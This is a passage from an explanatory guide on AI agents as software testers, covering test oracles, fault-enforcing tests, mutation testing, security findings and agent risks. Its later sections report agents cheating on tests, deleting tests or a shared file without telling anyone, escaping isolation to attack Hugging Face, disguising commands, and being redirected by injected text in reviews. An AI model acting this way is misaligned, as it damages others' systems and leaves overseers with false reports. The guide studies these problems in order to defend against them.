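| **PinATA with Claude 3.5 Sonnet** | 94% | 47% | 9.4 and 47.7 | 0.9 and 52.5 |
| **SWEeper-Bench's verifier** | 99.8% | 99.2% | 10.0 and 0.7 | 1.0 and 0.8 |

In a shop where 99 of 100 features work, even the verifier would raise nearly one false alarm for each real fault, and PinATA would raise more than 50.

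A pass from the hypothetical tester is also only limited evidence that a feature works. If one feature in 100 is broken, a pass lowers the chance that a given feature is broken from 1% to 0.4%.

Published precision figures also depend on the base rate of faults. Kong and colleagues revised their generated applications until the applications contained enough faults to distinguish the agents. Most agents had a precision of around 30% or less on these applications. With the same error rates, their precision would be even lower in a mature shop with few faults.

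The share of working features that the tester wrongly reports as faulty would transfer better from one application to another, but exploration rarely produces this figure. As *Off-the-Shelf Autonomous Agents for Game Playtesting* (2026) points out, it requires a defined set of things that work, and when an agent explores an application, nobody has counted the working features it looked at. The share of reports that are false is much easier to measure, but it changes with the number of faults in the application.

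Some apparent false alarms are real faults that nobody had listed. *PROBE* (2026) compared bugs that coding agents reported with bugs that the software's maintainers later fixed. Only about 7% of the reports matched, but a panel of language models judged 85% of the agents' findings to be valid. These agents searched code for bugs rather than clicking through screens, and a panel of models can be wrong. Still, someone should check a sample of the unmatched reports before concluding that a testing agent is mostly wrong.

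How much false alarms matter is open to argument. *GBQA* (2026), a benchmark of testers for games, scores only the share of bugs found, because a missed bug may reach users while a reviewer can filter out a false report. Chevrot and colleagues also put sensitivity first. That is reasonable when faults are common or very damaging. But if a developer at the shop needs 20 minutes to check each report, the invented tester's reports take 38 minutes of checking per real fault when 10 features are broken, and more than three and a half hours when only one is. That time would be well spent on finding a checkout that charges customers twice, but probably not on finding a misspelled label. Developers may also stop reading the reports carefully after ten false ones in a row.

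The shop could run the tester twice and keep only the faults it reports both times. If the errors were independent, the false alarms in the case with one broken feature would fall from 5.9 to about 0.4, but the tester would catch only 36% of faults. Agents often repeat the same mistake, so the real drop in false alarms would be smaller.

A more promising approach is to turn each report into exact steps with an expected result, and have an agent repeat them on a fresh copy of the site. Agents are best at this kind of task, and repeating the steps should remove false alarms caused by a slow page or a missed click. It won't help when the expected result is wrong. For example, if the tester believes the voucher should also reduce the shipping charge, a second agent with the same instructions will confirm a fault that isn't there.

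## Agents that write tests, and how they know the right answer

A tester agent can also write its tests as code, which the shop can rerun after every change without paying for a model each time. Each test needs an expected result, which the agent has to get from somewhere.

Suppose the shop advertises 10% off orders of $100 or more. The condition in the code should be `total >= 100`, but a programmer typed `total > 100`, so a customer who buys four $25 mugs pays $100 instead of $90. An agent asked to write tests for this code may read the condition, conclude that the discount starts above $100, and write a test that expects the four mugs to cost $100. That test passes despite the bug. This is the oracle problem again, because the agent needed a source for the right price and used the code it was supposed to check.

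Until someone notices the fault, the test makes it look intended. When a programmer later corrects the condition, the test fails, and the programmer has to work out whether the correction or the test is wrong. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis, 2026) calls this kind of test "fault-enforcing". Focalboard's existing tests misled Claude Opus 5 about the sharing bug in a similar way.

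### Revising a test until it passes

An agent that starts with the right price can still end up with the wrong one:

1. The agent reads the shop's terms and writes a test that expects the four mugs to cost $90.
2. The harness runs the test and returns an error: expected 90, got 100.
3. The agent changes the 90 to 100.
4. The test passes, and the harness keeps it.

A developer who saw the error would look for the fault in both the code and the test. Charoosaei and colleagues point out that tools for generating regression tests treat the code as correct, so they repair or discard a failing test. That often makes sense, since a new test may fail just because the agent misspelled a function's name. But a test that reveals a fault in the current code also fails, so a tool that keeps only passing tests never keeps it. This happens even when the agent has no intention of tampering with the results.

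Charoosaei and colleagues sort tests into four classes by running each one on the faulty code and on the corrected code.

| Class | Faulty code | Corrected code | Example from the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fault-revealing** | Fails | Passes | A $100 order costs $90 |
| **Fault-enforcing** | Passes | Fails | A $100 order costs $100 |
| **Weak** | Passes | Passes | A $150 order costs $135 |
| **Invalid** | Fails | Fails | A $150 order costs $140 |

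While the fault is in the code, the loop can keep only weak and fault-enforcing tests.

### Planted faults as a measure of tests

A team can find out how much its tests notice by planting small faults in the code and rerunning them. Suppose the shop's condition is correct and its two tests check that a $50 order costs $50 and a $150 order costs $135. Together they run every line of the discount code. A tester now plants three faults, one at a time:

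| Planted fault | Caught by the two tests? |
|---|---|
| **The discount is 1% instead of 10%** | Yes, because the $150 order costs $148.50 |
| **Orders below $100 get the discount and larger ones don't** | Yes, because the $50 order costs $45 |
| **The discount starts above $100** | No |

The tests catch two of the three faults, and adding a test with an order of exactly $100 would catch the third. The usual score is:

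score = planted faults caught / planted faults that some test could catch

The denominator excludes changes that don't affect how the program behaves. If every price is in whole dollars, `total > 99` does the same as `total >= 100`, so no test can tell them apart. Testers call such a change an equivalent mutant, and no general method can identify all of them. *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (Harper, Gulati and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent built to look for them. Of the changes the agent labelled equivalent, 79% were, and it found 47% of all the equivalent ones. Simple preprocessing raised these figures to 95% and 96%.

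The score can also reward the wrong tests. If the shop's code already has the faulty condition `total > 100`, a tool might plant a "fault" by changing it to `total >= 100`, which is the correct rule. The test that expects a $100 order to cost $100 would catch this change and improve the score. Planted faults therefore measure how thoroughly the tests check the code's current behaviour, but they don't show whether that behaviour is right unless somebody knows which version is correct.

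### What 145 faulty changes showed

Charoosaei and colleagues knew which version of the code was correct because they planted the faults themselves. They took 145 changes that developers had made to the Python projects SciPy (scientific computing), Qiskit (quantum computing) and pandas (data analysis). They treated the developers' version of each change as correct and planted 60,780 faults, such as a reversed comparison or an altered constant, in or near the changed code.

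They then dropped the faults that the project's own tests caught, since developers would probably have noticed those before accepting the change. They also dropped any fault that a language model couldn't catch in eight attempts when it saw both versions of the code. For each remaining fault, Claude Haiku 4.5 received the old code, the faulty new code and the differences between them, but not the correct version, and wrote a test for the changed lines. It had up to six turns to make the test pass. The researchers kept tests that still failed after that, although an ordinary tool would have discarded them.

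| Class of test | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fault-revealing** | 2.6% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| **Fault-enforcing** | 16.9% | 8.4% | 16.9% |
| **Weak** | 64.6% | 69.5% | 41.4% |
| **Invalid** | 15.9% | 19.7% | 37.0% |

Fault-enforcing tests were 3.5 to 6.5 times as common as fault-revealing ones. An ordinary tool would have discarded all the fault-revealing tests, leaving the developer with only tests that missed the fault or enforced it.

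Many of the fault-enforcing tests expected an error. In one SciPy example, the planted fault reversed a check for a missing component, so calling a function with its default settings raised an error. The generated test asserted that the default call should raise that error, although a person would probably find it odd for a function's default settings to fail.

The researchers next followed the fault-enforcing tests through later versions of each project, putting the same fault back into every version. At the end, 83% to 91% of the tests still passed with their fault present. Almost all the others dropped out of the analysis because someone had rewritten the faulty code. Only seven of 2,480 tests began to catch their fault, all because later changes to pandas made the fault cause a crash or an error. Across all later versions, the developers' own tests caught only 6% of the faults in Qiskit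 and 8% in pandas, compared with 36% in SciPy.

These persistence figures show that a fault-enforcing test doesn't correct itself as a project grows. They don't measure how long a real bug would last, because the researchers kept reinserting the fault and no developer had a chance to fix it.

The 8% to 17% rate also applies only to code that contains a fault. If one change in ten were faulty and the rates stayed the same, about 1% to 2% of all generated tests would enforce a fault. A team that accepts thousands of generated tests would still have dozens that enforce a fault.

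Planted faults are also simpler than many real ones. A programmer who misunderstands the returns policy may write a whole function that consistently does the wrong thing, which is hard to imitate by changing one symbol. Charoosaei and colleagues think the share of fault-revealing tests is probably too high because many of those tests caught obvious and unrealistic faults. They also used only one fairly small model, so the study can't show how stronger models would behave. They suspect that stronger models might be even more faithful to the instruction to make tests pass, but such models might also be better at recognizing that the code is wrong.

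EvoSuite and Pynguin, older tools that generate tests without a language model, also take their expected results from what the code does, so they have the same problem. A language model can do better because it can read a requirement.

### Seven sources of the right answer

*LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) reviews 83 studies in which a language model wrote the oracle or acted as one. It identifies seven sources a tester could cite to defend a verdict. The table shows how many studies mainly relied on each source and how each would apply to the shop's $100 order.

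| Source of the expected result | Studies | The $100 order |
|---|---|---|
| **Written requirements** | 35 | Expects $90 and finds the fault |
| **The current code or its existing tests** | 17 | Expects $100 and confirms the fault |
| **The model's own knowledge** | 17 | Depends on what the model assumes about discounts |
| **Criteria from a person** | 7 | Finds the fault if the person thinks of this case |
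| **Another implementation** | 5 | Finds the fault if the other program has the rule right |
| **An earlier version** | 2 | Finds the fault only if it is new |
| **Crashes and malformed output** | 0 | Misses the fault, because a wrong price doesn't crash |

Four studies used crashes or malformed output as a secondary source. None used them as the primary source, partly because Mughal and Bilal left out studies in which only a crash could signal a failure.

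The source of the right answer is separate from how a tester computes the verdict. A judge model with the shop's terms in its prompt relies on written requirements, while the same judge without the terms relies on its own knowledge. Both may give the same verdict on the $100 order, but only the first judge's verdict can be checked against a document. Mughal and Bilal stress that their view of which sources deserve more trust is a conceptual argument, since they did not measure error rates. An outdated written requirement can be a worse source than a well-tested second program.

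Only 13 of the 83 studies planted faults to see whether the oracles caught them, while 52 compared the model's oracle with a known one. An oracle can resemble a correct one and still be too loose to catch anything. In the shop, a test that only checks that the price is above zero would be accurate but would miss most wrong prices. In all, 38 studies reported weak or missing checks as a problem, and 11 reported overly strict ones.

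### Testing against another program

Another program can serve as an oracle, since it can readily produce outputs for any number of test inputs. In *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation*, Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026) examined what happens when testers trust a single program in this role. They used programming competition tasks, which come with many correct and faulty solutions from contestants. A model read each task and proposed test inputs. The researchers took the expected outputs from one accepted solution and scored the tests by how many faulty solutions they caught.

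The researchers compared the model's first set of inputs with a larger set made by automatically altering them. The larger set appeared to catch 11 to 13 percentage points more of the faulty solutions. The researchers then ran the same tests on the other accepted solutions and removed every test on which any of these failed or gave a different answer. This reduced the improvement to between −1.5 and 2.2 points. Most of the original improvement had come from inputs that the task didn't allow, on which even correct programs may behave differently.

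The shop would have this problem if it tested its new checkout against the old one. For an order of minus one mugs, the old checkout might charge −$12 and the new one might show an error. The results differ, but neither the shop's terms nor common sense gives a right price.

Using several programs reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. Two doctoral students, who didn't know how the programs had behaved, reviewed 300 inputs on which the accepted solutions had failed or disagreed. The researchers estimate from these reviews that about 94% of such inputs were invalid and 4% were valid. A tester who discards all of them will therefore lose a few good tests, perhaps including some that reveal a fault in an accepted program.

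Liang and colleagues also checked how well the models could supply the answers themselves. On 114 tasks, they compared each model's expected output with that of three accepted solutions, in cases where all three agreed. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B matched 28% of the time and Qwen3.5-9B matched 50%. Both are small models, and larger ones would do better on many of these tasks. The models had the full task description, but they still had to work out the answer to a difficult problem, which is often as hard as writing the program.

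Feedback from running the tests didn't clearly help either. In a three-round version, the researchers told the model which faulty solutions its earlier tests had caught. They compared this with equally detailed but scrambled feedback, which matched tests to the wrong faults. Accurate feedback did between 0.5 points worse and 2.0 points better than scrambled feedback, depending on the model and the tasks, and the largest difference disappeared when both versions had the same number of usable inputs.

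### Testing against the requirements

Most of the shop's rules need much less calculation than a competition problem. In *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions*, Ma and Eisty (2026) tested whether models can turn such rules into oracles. They took 10 real bugs from a Java library and described the corrected behaviour of each in plain language. Each of five models received only this description and the details needed to make its code run, then wrote a program that gives the expected result for any input.

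The best model, DeepSeek-V3, agreed with the researchers' own reading of the requirement in 88.9% of cases, and the weakest, Mistral-7B, in 66.2%. Four of the five models agreed with the requirement more often than with the library's actual behaviour. The difference was only two to three percentage points, but an agent that copies the code would agree more often with the behaviour.

The models' results varied widely by rule. All five got a rule about time zones completely right, but none did well on a rule for choosing a number format by counting digits. How vaguely a rule was worded didn't predict whether the models would get it wrong, though ten bugs are too few to rule out a connection.

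The study's task was also easier than ordinary work because Ma and Eisty wrote each requirement after seeing how developers had fixed the bug, so it always covered the behaviour in question. In ordinary work, a shop's terms may say "10% off orders over $100" when the owner meant to include orders of exactly $100. An agent that follows those terms will write a test that the faulty code passes, and only the owner can say that the test and the code are both wrong.

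### Writing tests before the code

The simplest remedy is to write the tests before the code exists. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured how much this helps. They had models write solutions to programming tasks and kept faulty solutions that failed at most half of the reference tests. For each task they used the solution whose fault was hardest to trigger. Five models then wrote tests, either by continuing the conversation that contained the faulty code or in a new conversation that contained only the task description.

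The tests found about 14% of the faults when the model had seen the code and 25% when it had not. All five models did better without the code. The models could revise tests only to make them run and could not change an expected result after a failure, so seeing the faulty code was enough by itself to lower the score.

In a related experiment, the model received both the code and the task description in a new conversation. It found hardly any more faults than with the code alone, so adding the shop's terms to the prompt may not help much if the agent can also see the code. Asking the model to reason step by step or check its own tests didn't make up for the loss.

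Line coverage doesn't explain the difference, because both sets of tests ran 95% to 99% of the lines. In many cases, tests written without the code were less likely to use an input on which the faulty and correct programs differ. But when they did use one, they expected the right answer more often. Reading the code seems to help a model choose inputs but to make its expected results less accurate.

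The shop could use this by dividing the work between two agents. One reads the code, notices a comparison with 100 and proposes orders of $99, $100 and $101. The other sees only those orders and the shop's terms, and gives the price of each. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) used a similar division to prepare its tests. It took inputs that distinguished the faulty programs from the correct ones, and had a model write the expected behaviour from the task description.

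Separating code writing from test writing therefore mainly means hiding the code from the agent that writes the tests. Konstantinou and colleagues used the same model for the code and the tests, so their results don't show whether using a different model for the tests would work better. A different model might help when a rule is ambiguous, because two copies of the same model could misread it in the same way.

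Even the better method missed three quarters of the faults. The faults were deliberately hard to trigger and the models were mostly small, so a stronger agent testing ordinary code would probably find more. Still, the shop shouldn't treat tests written from its terms as proof that the code follows them.

### Generating tests to catch planted faults at Meta

Meta uses planted faults to decide which tests to write. Its system, ACH, starts with a concern, such as a leak of private data. A language model plants faults related to that concern, and ACH generates tests for the faults that existing tests miss. A new test passes on the current code and fails on the code with the planted fault.

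Harper and colleagues applied ACH to 10,795 classes (units of code) in Meta's Android apps, where it planted 9,095 faults and produced 571 tests. Messenger and WhatsApp engineers accepted 73% of the tests they reviewed and judged 36% relevant to privacy. Requiring each test to catch a planted fault keeps out tests that run the code without checking anything.

But ACH still requires its tests to pass on the current code. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025), a paper from Meta, calls them hardening tests because they protect the code against future faults. A hardening test for the shop's faulty discount could also protect the fault, by failing when someone corrects it.

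Becker, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta*, therefore generate tests that are meant to fail. The system runs overnight on proposed changes that look risky:

1. A language model reads the change, its title and its summary, and infers what the programmer intended.
2. It lists ways in which an attempt to do this could go wrong.
3. It plants each of these possible faults in the old version of the code.
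4. It writes tests that pass on the old version and fail on the version with the planted fault.
5. The system runs the tests on the proposed change. A test that fails there may have found a real fault.

Suppose the shop's old checkout applied the discount correctly, and a programmer rewrites it to support vouchers. The model lists "orders of exactly $100 lose their discount" as a risk and writes a test for it. The test checks that a $100 order comes to $90 after the discount. It passes on the old checkout and fails on the new one.

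A failure doesn't prove that the change is wrong, because the shop may have decided to start the discount above $100. Meta's system uses the old version as its oracle, so somebody has to say whether the difference was intended. Becker and colleagues first used automatic checks to remove likely false alarms, which cut human review by about 70%. They then sent short messages to 41 engineers asking whether the change in behaviour was deliberate.

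Eight of the 41 reports, about one in five, confirmed a fault, and four of those faults would have caused serious failures. Since engineers needed only a few minutes to dismiss a report of an intended change, the system seems worthwhile for Meta. A smaller company whose failures do less harm might reasonably decide otherwise, especially as the system has to generate many tests to get a few reports. The system also can't find a fault that was already in the old version.

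### Why security faults are easier to confirm

Some events, such as a program crashing when it opens a picture, count as failures under any specification, so a tester can identify them without consulting the requirements. Becker and colleagues use the established term "implicit oracle" for such signs of failure.

Many security faults give signs of this kind. One common type makes a program write data outside the memory set aside for it, and an agent can demonstrate this with a file that crashes the program. For other types, the agent can carry out the attack. If it logs in to a copy of the shop as one customer and retrieves another customer's invented address, the address is evidence of the fault, and someone else can repeat the steps without trusting the agent's account. The test still depends on the expectation that customers shouldn't see each other's addresses, but few people would dispute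 that.

Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals for a programme in which Claude Mythos Preview and other Claude models look for security faults in open-source software. Outside security firms reproduce a finding, decide whether it is real and how severe it is, and write a report for the people who maintain the software. These are the totals on November 2, 2026:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| **Candidates from the models** | 37,966 |
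| **Reviewed by outside firms** | 6,376 |
| **Confirmed as real** | 6,009 |
| **Reviewed but not confirmed** | 367 |
| **Reported to maintainers** | 5,087 |
| **Known to be patched** | 629 |

The firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed, a far higher share than the exploring testers achieved on ordinary web applications. The share may differ for the other 31,590 candidates, because Anthropic gives priority to the faults that look most severe. The reported findings also include 3,225 that went to maintainers without the firms' review. The confirmed share doesn't measure how many faults the models missed.

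Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the confirmed share of findings includes duplicates and faults that maintainers are unlikely to fix, for example because an attacker can't normally reach the code. Some totals fell in November because Anthropic found that many of its reports described the same faults.

A fault's severity has proved harder to judge than its existence. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives earlier results for 1,752 findings that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical. Reviewers confirmed that 90.6% were real, but only 62.4% were high or critical. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compares ratings for the findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3%. A crash can show that a fault is real, but the fault's severity depends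 on who can trigger it and what they would gain.

Garrity, who works for the security company VulnCheck, also doubts the confirmed share, because Anthropic's public record then had more withdrawn or duplicate entries (247) than fixed ones (202). This evidence is weaker because Anthropic also withdraws an entry when it edits the details and issues a new one, and because many real faults were still waiting for a fix. According to Anthropic, a high or critical fault takes two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers have asked it to send reports more slowly.

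In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), Daniel Stenberg, lead developer of the widely used data-transfer program curl, describes a report from Mythos that listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of work, curl's security team accepted one, classed another as an ordinary bug and rejected three as false alarms.

*curl on OSS-Scanner* describes another batch of 45 AI-generated reports. The team classified five as vulnerabilities, 36 as ordinary bugs, three as not bugs and one as completely wrong. The share that counts as correct depends on what the reviewer is checking for, since 91% of the reports described real faults but only 11% described vulnerabilities. The completely wrong report had the correct behaviour backwards, and following its advice would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about.

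## What can go wrong when an agent does the testing

A tester agent can miss a fault in the checkout. It can also cause new problems, for example by emailing the shop's real customers or rewriting a test that was correct.

### Buttons that delete, pay and send

A tester has to press the buttons that change things, because faults there do the most harm. Scripted tests press them too, but a developer has read the script and knows which buttons will be pressed. An exploring agent chooses what to press as it goes, so nobody can be sure beforehand that it won't open the newsletter page and press "Send to all customers".

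| What the tester does | What could go wrong | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| **Pays for a kettle** | The shop charges a real card and the warehouse ships the kettle | A dummy card, and no connection to the warehouse |
| **Sends a newsletter** | Real customers receive it | Invented customers, and a mail server that stores messages instead of sending them |
| **Deletes a product** | The product disappears from the live shop | A separate database, and a login that works only in the test copy |
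| **Places 5,000 orders** | The live shop slows down because it shares a server with the test copy | A limit on orders in the harness |

These safeguards work whatever the agent decides to do, so they are more dependable than telling the agent to be careful. Slack's practice of running agent-driven tests only in test workspaces covers most of them. The login needs particular attention, because a test copy won't protect the live shop if the agent can find the live password in a settings file.

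Most evidence of such damage comes from agents doing work other than testing, like the coding agent that deleted PocketOS's live database. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a smaller case from a safety test by the security company Gray Swan. An agent had to free up space in file storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it. A tester agent told to clean up after itself could easily do the same.

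An agent's connections to outside systems need limits too. In July 2026, OpenAI was evaluating how well its agents could exploit weaknesses in software. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, communicated on a message board they had set up. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They seem to have attacked it mainly to learn how the evaluation scored them.

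This incident happened during an evaluation in which agents were assigned to exploit software, and OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes it mainly to an internal research prototype that the company did not intend to release. An agent checking a voucher in a routine software test is in a very different position. But the agents got around their isolation by using a service they needed for installing software, and a shop's testing agent may need similar services. The shop should allow only the connections the test requires and check what else the agent could do with each one.

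Many of the agents also had tasks that were practically impossible. Mint's *When AI learns to cheat* reports OpenAI's finding that 198 of the 898 tasks were of this kind, and that they made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Infosecurity Magazine's *You Are Not the Target of AI Agents* lists conditions that make unintended hacking more likely: the task is very hard or impossible, only the final answer counts, the agents have a wide range of tools, and harm to others doesn't affect the score.

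An ordinary testing agent can meet most of these conditions. If the shop tells it to make every test pass, and one test expects the wrong price, the agent has an impossible task that it may be able to "complete" by changing something it shouldn't. It needs a way to report that it couldn't finish, like the "inconclusive" verdict in Salva's tester, and the shop should accept that result.

The shop also needs a record that the agent can't alter. In about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated, agents disguised some of their commands, though only on a small scale. A log kept by the test server would show what reached the shop.

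### Text that redirects the tester

A testing agent reads text that strangers wrote, so prompt injection can affect it, just as it can affect the support agent. An attacker might plant a product review that tells the tester to report that the checkout works, or to enter its password on another site. *Autonomous Intelligent Agents for Natural-Language-Driven Web Execution with Integrated Security Assurance* (2026), which describes an agent for testing websites, lists error messages, hidden text and page descriptions as places where such instructions can appear. According to the paper, the system has no principled defence against them yet.

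Models differ in how well they resist these attacks. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives results from Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker, a set of public safety tests launched in December 2026. Within 15 attempts, attackers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time. These figures are for agents in general, and a testing agent in a private copy of the shop may never meet an attack if the shop fills the copy with invented reviews instead of real ones.

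Some hostile text may come from the testing itself. To check the shop's security, one tester might post a review containing planted instructions, and another might read it the next day. Restoring the database after each run prevents this.

Sometimes the tester has to open pages the shop doesn't control, such as a payment company's. Giving the tester limited credentials reduces what an attacker could gain by hijacking it through one of those pages. The shop can also have code check the database for the $72 order, so a hijacked tester can't make the checkout test pass just by reporting that the checkout works.

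### Tests that repair themselves

Interface tests often break for harmless reasons, so some tools have a language model edit and rerun a failing test until it passes. But if the test failed because the software is broken, changing the test hides the fault.

If a programmer breaks the discount on the four $25 mugs, for example, the tool might change the test's expected price from $90 to $100, and the test would then fail once someone fixed the discount. Changing only the locator can also hide a fault. If the "Cancel order" button disappears from the order page, the tool might choose a "Cancel" button that closes a pop-up. The click works, so the test passes unless it also checks the order's status.

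*Practical Limits of Autonomous Test Repair* (Lee, 2026) analysed 126 days of reports from a system whose agents chose what to test in a business application, wrote the tests and repaired the ones that failed. One test required a value to equal 5. During the fourth repair, the agent loosened the check so that almost any value except zero or an empty one would pass. In another group of tests, the agent repeatedly failed to repair one case and then deleted it without telling anyone, and the final report showed a 100% pass rate.

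The system got its tests to pass in seven of ten groups, or five if you leave out the two where it weakened or deleted a test. Lee doesn't identify any application fault that either change hid. The study covers a single system, and one person classified the results, so it can't show how often such changes happen elsewhere.

It does show why a repair tool might delete tests. Of 636 test runs, 432 failed, and 120 of the 300 reports included timeouts in navigation or the test environment. If a slow server causes the failure, editing the test won't fix it, so the tool may delete the test to make the failure go away.

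The tool in *Improving LLM-Driven Test Generation by Learning from Mocking Information* (2026) has a model revise failing tests until they all pass or it runs out of attempts. The tool in *Multi-Agent LLM Collaboration for Unit Test Generation via Human-Testing-Inspired Workflows* (2026) instead keeps failing tests that look valid. In that paper's breakdown of 154 bugs, 70% involved poor handling of invalid input and 19% involved functions that didn't behave as intended. The first kind is usually easier to recognize because it produces an error, whereas a function that calculates the wrong price can still return a plausible number.

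An agent that tries to be careful can still make the opposite mistake, changing correct code to satisfy an outdated test. *Agentic Program Repair from Test Failures at Scale* (2025), about a system at Meta, notes that there is no way to know in advance whether a failing test calls for a change to the code or to the test. Engineers often complained that the agent had undone or altered their new code when it should have updated the test. If the shop deliberately raised the discount threshold to $150, an agent might lower it again to satisfy the old test.

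Lee considers this a fundamental limit that better models and prompts can't remove by themselves. That seems right when nobody has written down what the software should do. But if the shop has clearly written in its terms that the discount starts at $100, a capable model can look up the rule before it edits the test.

Agents can also lose good tests by writing new ones from scratch. *Evaluating LLM-Based Test Generation Under Software Evolution* (2026) had models write tests for programs before and after small changes. When a change altered what the program did, the models wrote an average of 9.7 new tests and dropped 8.8 valid ones, although the change affected only about one line. They also replaced tests after changes that left the program's behaviour the same, and the new tests ran less of the code than the old ones.

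An earlier study discussed in *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) found that code changes made with agents more often added tests, while changes made without agents more often modified or deleted existing ones. This suggests that agents don't routinely remove tests from projects. It doesn't show that people do more harm, because deleting an outdated test can be the right decision.

Lee's safeguards let an agent repair locators if it checks each new one against the live page. A person has to approve any change to what a test checks and any reduction in the number of tests. The system should stop after six or seven failed repairs and handle environment failures separately.

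If the shop wrote the mug test after a real fault, it can also check the repaired test by putting that fault back into a copy of the code and running the test there. If the test passes, it no longer detects the fault it was written to catch.

### Cheating to get a pass

A repair tool can ruin a test while following its instructions. An agent may also make a test pass in a way that defeats the test's purpose, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, an agent told to make the mug test pass could write code that returns $90 for exactly four $25 mugs and leave the discount broken for every other basket. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), says that agents often write test answers directly into their code or exploit the tests themselves.

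TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes Gray Swan as saying that models can learn to satisfy a check without doing the work if training rewards them for passing. Gray Swan measured how often agents cheated in 25 scenarios, repeating each variant five times. It counted an agent as cheating if it tampered with the scorer, reached a goal in a way that undermined that goal, or crossed a boundary.

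| Model | Cheating rate |
|---|---|
| **GPT-6.2 Astra** | 0.8% |
| **Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5** | 4.1% each |
| **Gemini 4 models** | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| **Claude Opus 5** | 14.1% |
| **Four open-weight models** | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| **Grok 4.7** | 50.9% |
| **Gemini 3.8 Flash** | 62.8% |

The margins of error are wide. Faisal puts the plausible range for Opus 5.5 at 1.2% to 7.8%, so its exact rank is uncertain. But the gap between the top and bottom of the table is too large to be due to chance.

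Gray Swan's scenarios cover many kinds of work, including the shared file store, and each gives the agent an opportunity to cheat. The shop therefore can't tell from the rates how many of its test reports would be false. Gray Swan argues that even a low rate matters because agents meet such opportunities many times a day. If the shop's tester met 50 opportunities a week, a rate of 0.8% would mean about one cheat every two and a half weeks, and 4.1% about two a week.

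*Reward Hacking Benchmark* is closer to a tester's work, because one of its shortcuts is skipping a verification step. A tester that reported the $72 order as present without opening "My orders" would be taking the same shortcut. The study's 13 models, which are older, exploited the available shortcuts in 0% to 13.9% of cases. MIRI cites a finding by Thaman, the benchmark's author, that the model's written reasoning included an explicit rationale in 72% of the cheating episodes, so reading that reasoning could expose many cheats, but not all.

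Cheating can also spread from one agent to another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one test's expected answer was wrong. Vaid told them not to bypass tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of everyone's submissions, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked "accepted", compared with 4% of those that had seen only honest work.

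Most of the experiments used one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and results varied among the others. With one accepted cheat in the record, 86% of GPT-4.1 agents and 58% of GPT-5.6 Terra agents cheated. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But Vaid tested only one Anthropic model, and cites another study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

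These agents were doing a programmer's job, writing code to pass faulty tests, whereas a tester that finds a fault has a correct test and faulty code. But both kinds of agent face a check they can't honestly pass, and both can report the problem instead. The results are most relevant to a team whose coding and testing agents work from the same record. They don't show how often agents would cheat in ordinary testing, because every problem contained a faulty test and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments.

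Rejecting a cheat did not always stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated. A warning from an honest agent worked much better before the system had accepted the cheat. With the warning, 20% of agents cheated when the record didn't label their teammate's cheat, but 82% did when the record marked it "accepted".

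Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes hidden tests, so the agent can't tailor its code to them. The shop can also prevent its coding agent from editing tests and its tester from editing the checkout. Rewarding a tester for each fault it reports would encourage it to report false ones, because that is the easiest way to report more.

### When people stop checking

All of these safeguards depend on someone reading what the agent did, and Enoiu argues that people may gradually stop.

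A human tester works out what could go wrong, chooses a technique, writes the tests and judges whether they are enough. If an agent does all of this and a person only approves the result, the person may stop thinking about what else to test. Earlier research on automation found that people who are less involved in monitoring a system have more trouble stepping in when it fails.

The second problem is that a reader may accept a claim in a test report, such as "customers can use vouchers", without checking that the tests support it. This can happen when the agent writes the tests, the claim and a convincing explanation, which the reader takes as proof.

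Enoiu lists 12 forms of over-reliance. Four of them would be easy to fall into at the shop:

| What people accept without checking | What could happen at the shop |
|---|---|
| **The expected result** | The tester thinks a $100 order costs $100 |
| **The summary of a run** | "All tests passed" leaves out three tests that never ran |
| **Work passed to another agent** | The second agent tested vouchers and refunds, but never a refund on an order with a voucher |
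| **The agent's decision not to ask for help** | The returns policy was unclear, and the agent guessed |

Ordinary test scripts can also give people false confidence, since passing tests look reassuring whoever wrote them. Enoiu argues that agents differ because they can keep changing their tests after someone has inspected them.

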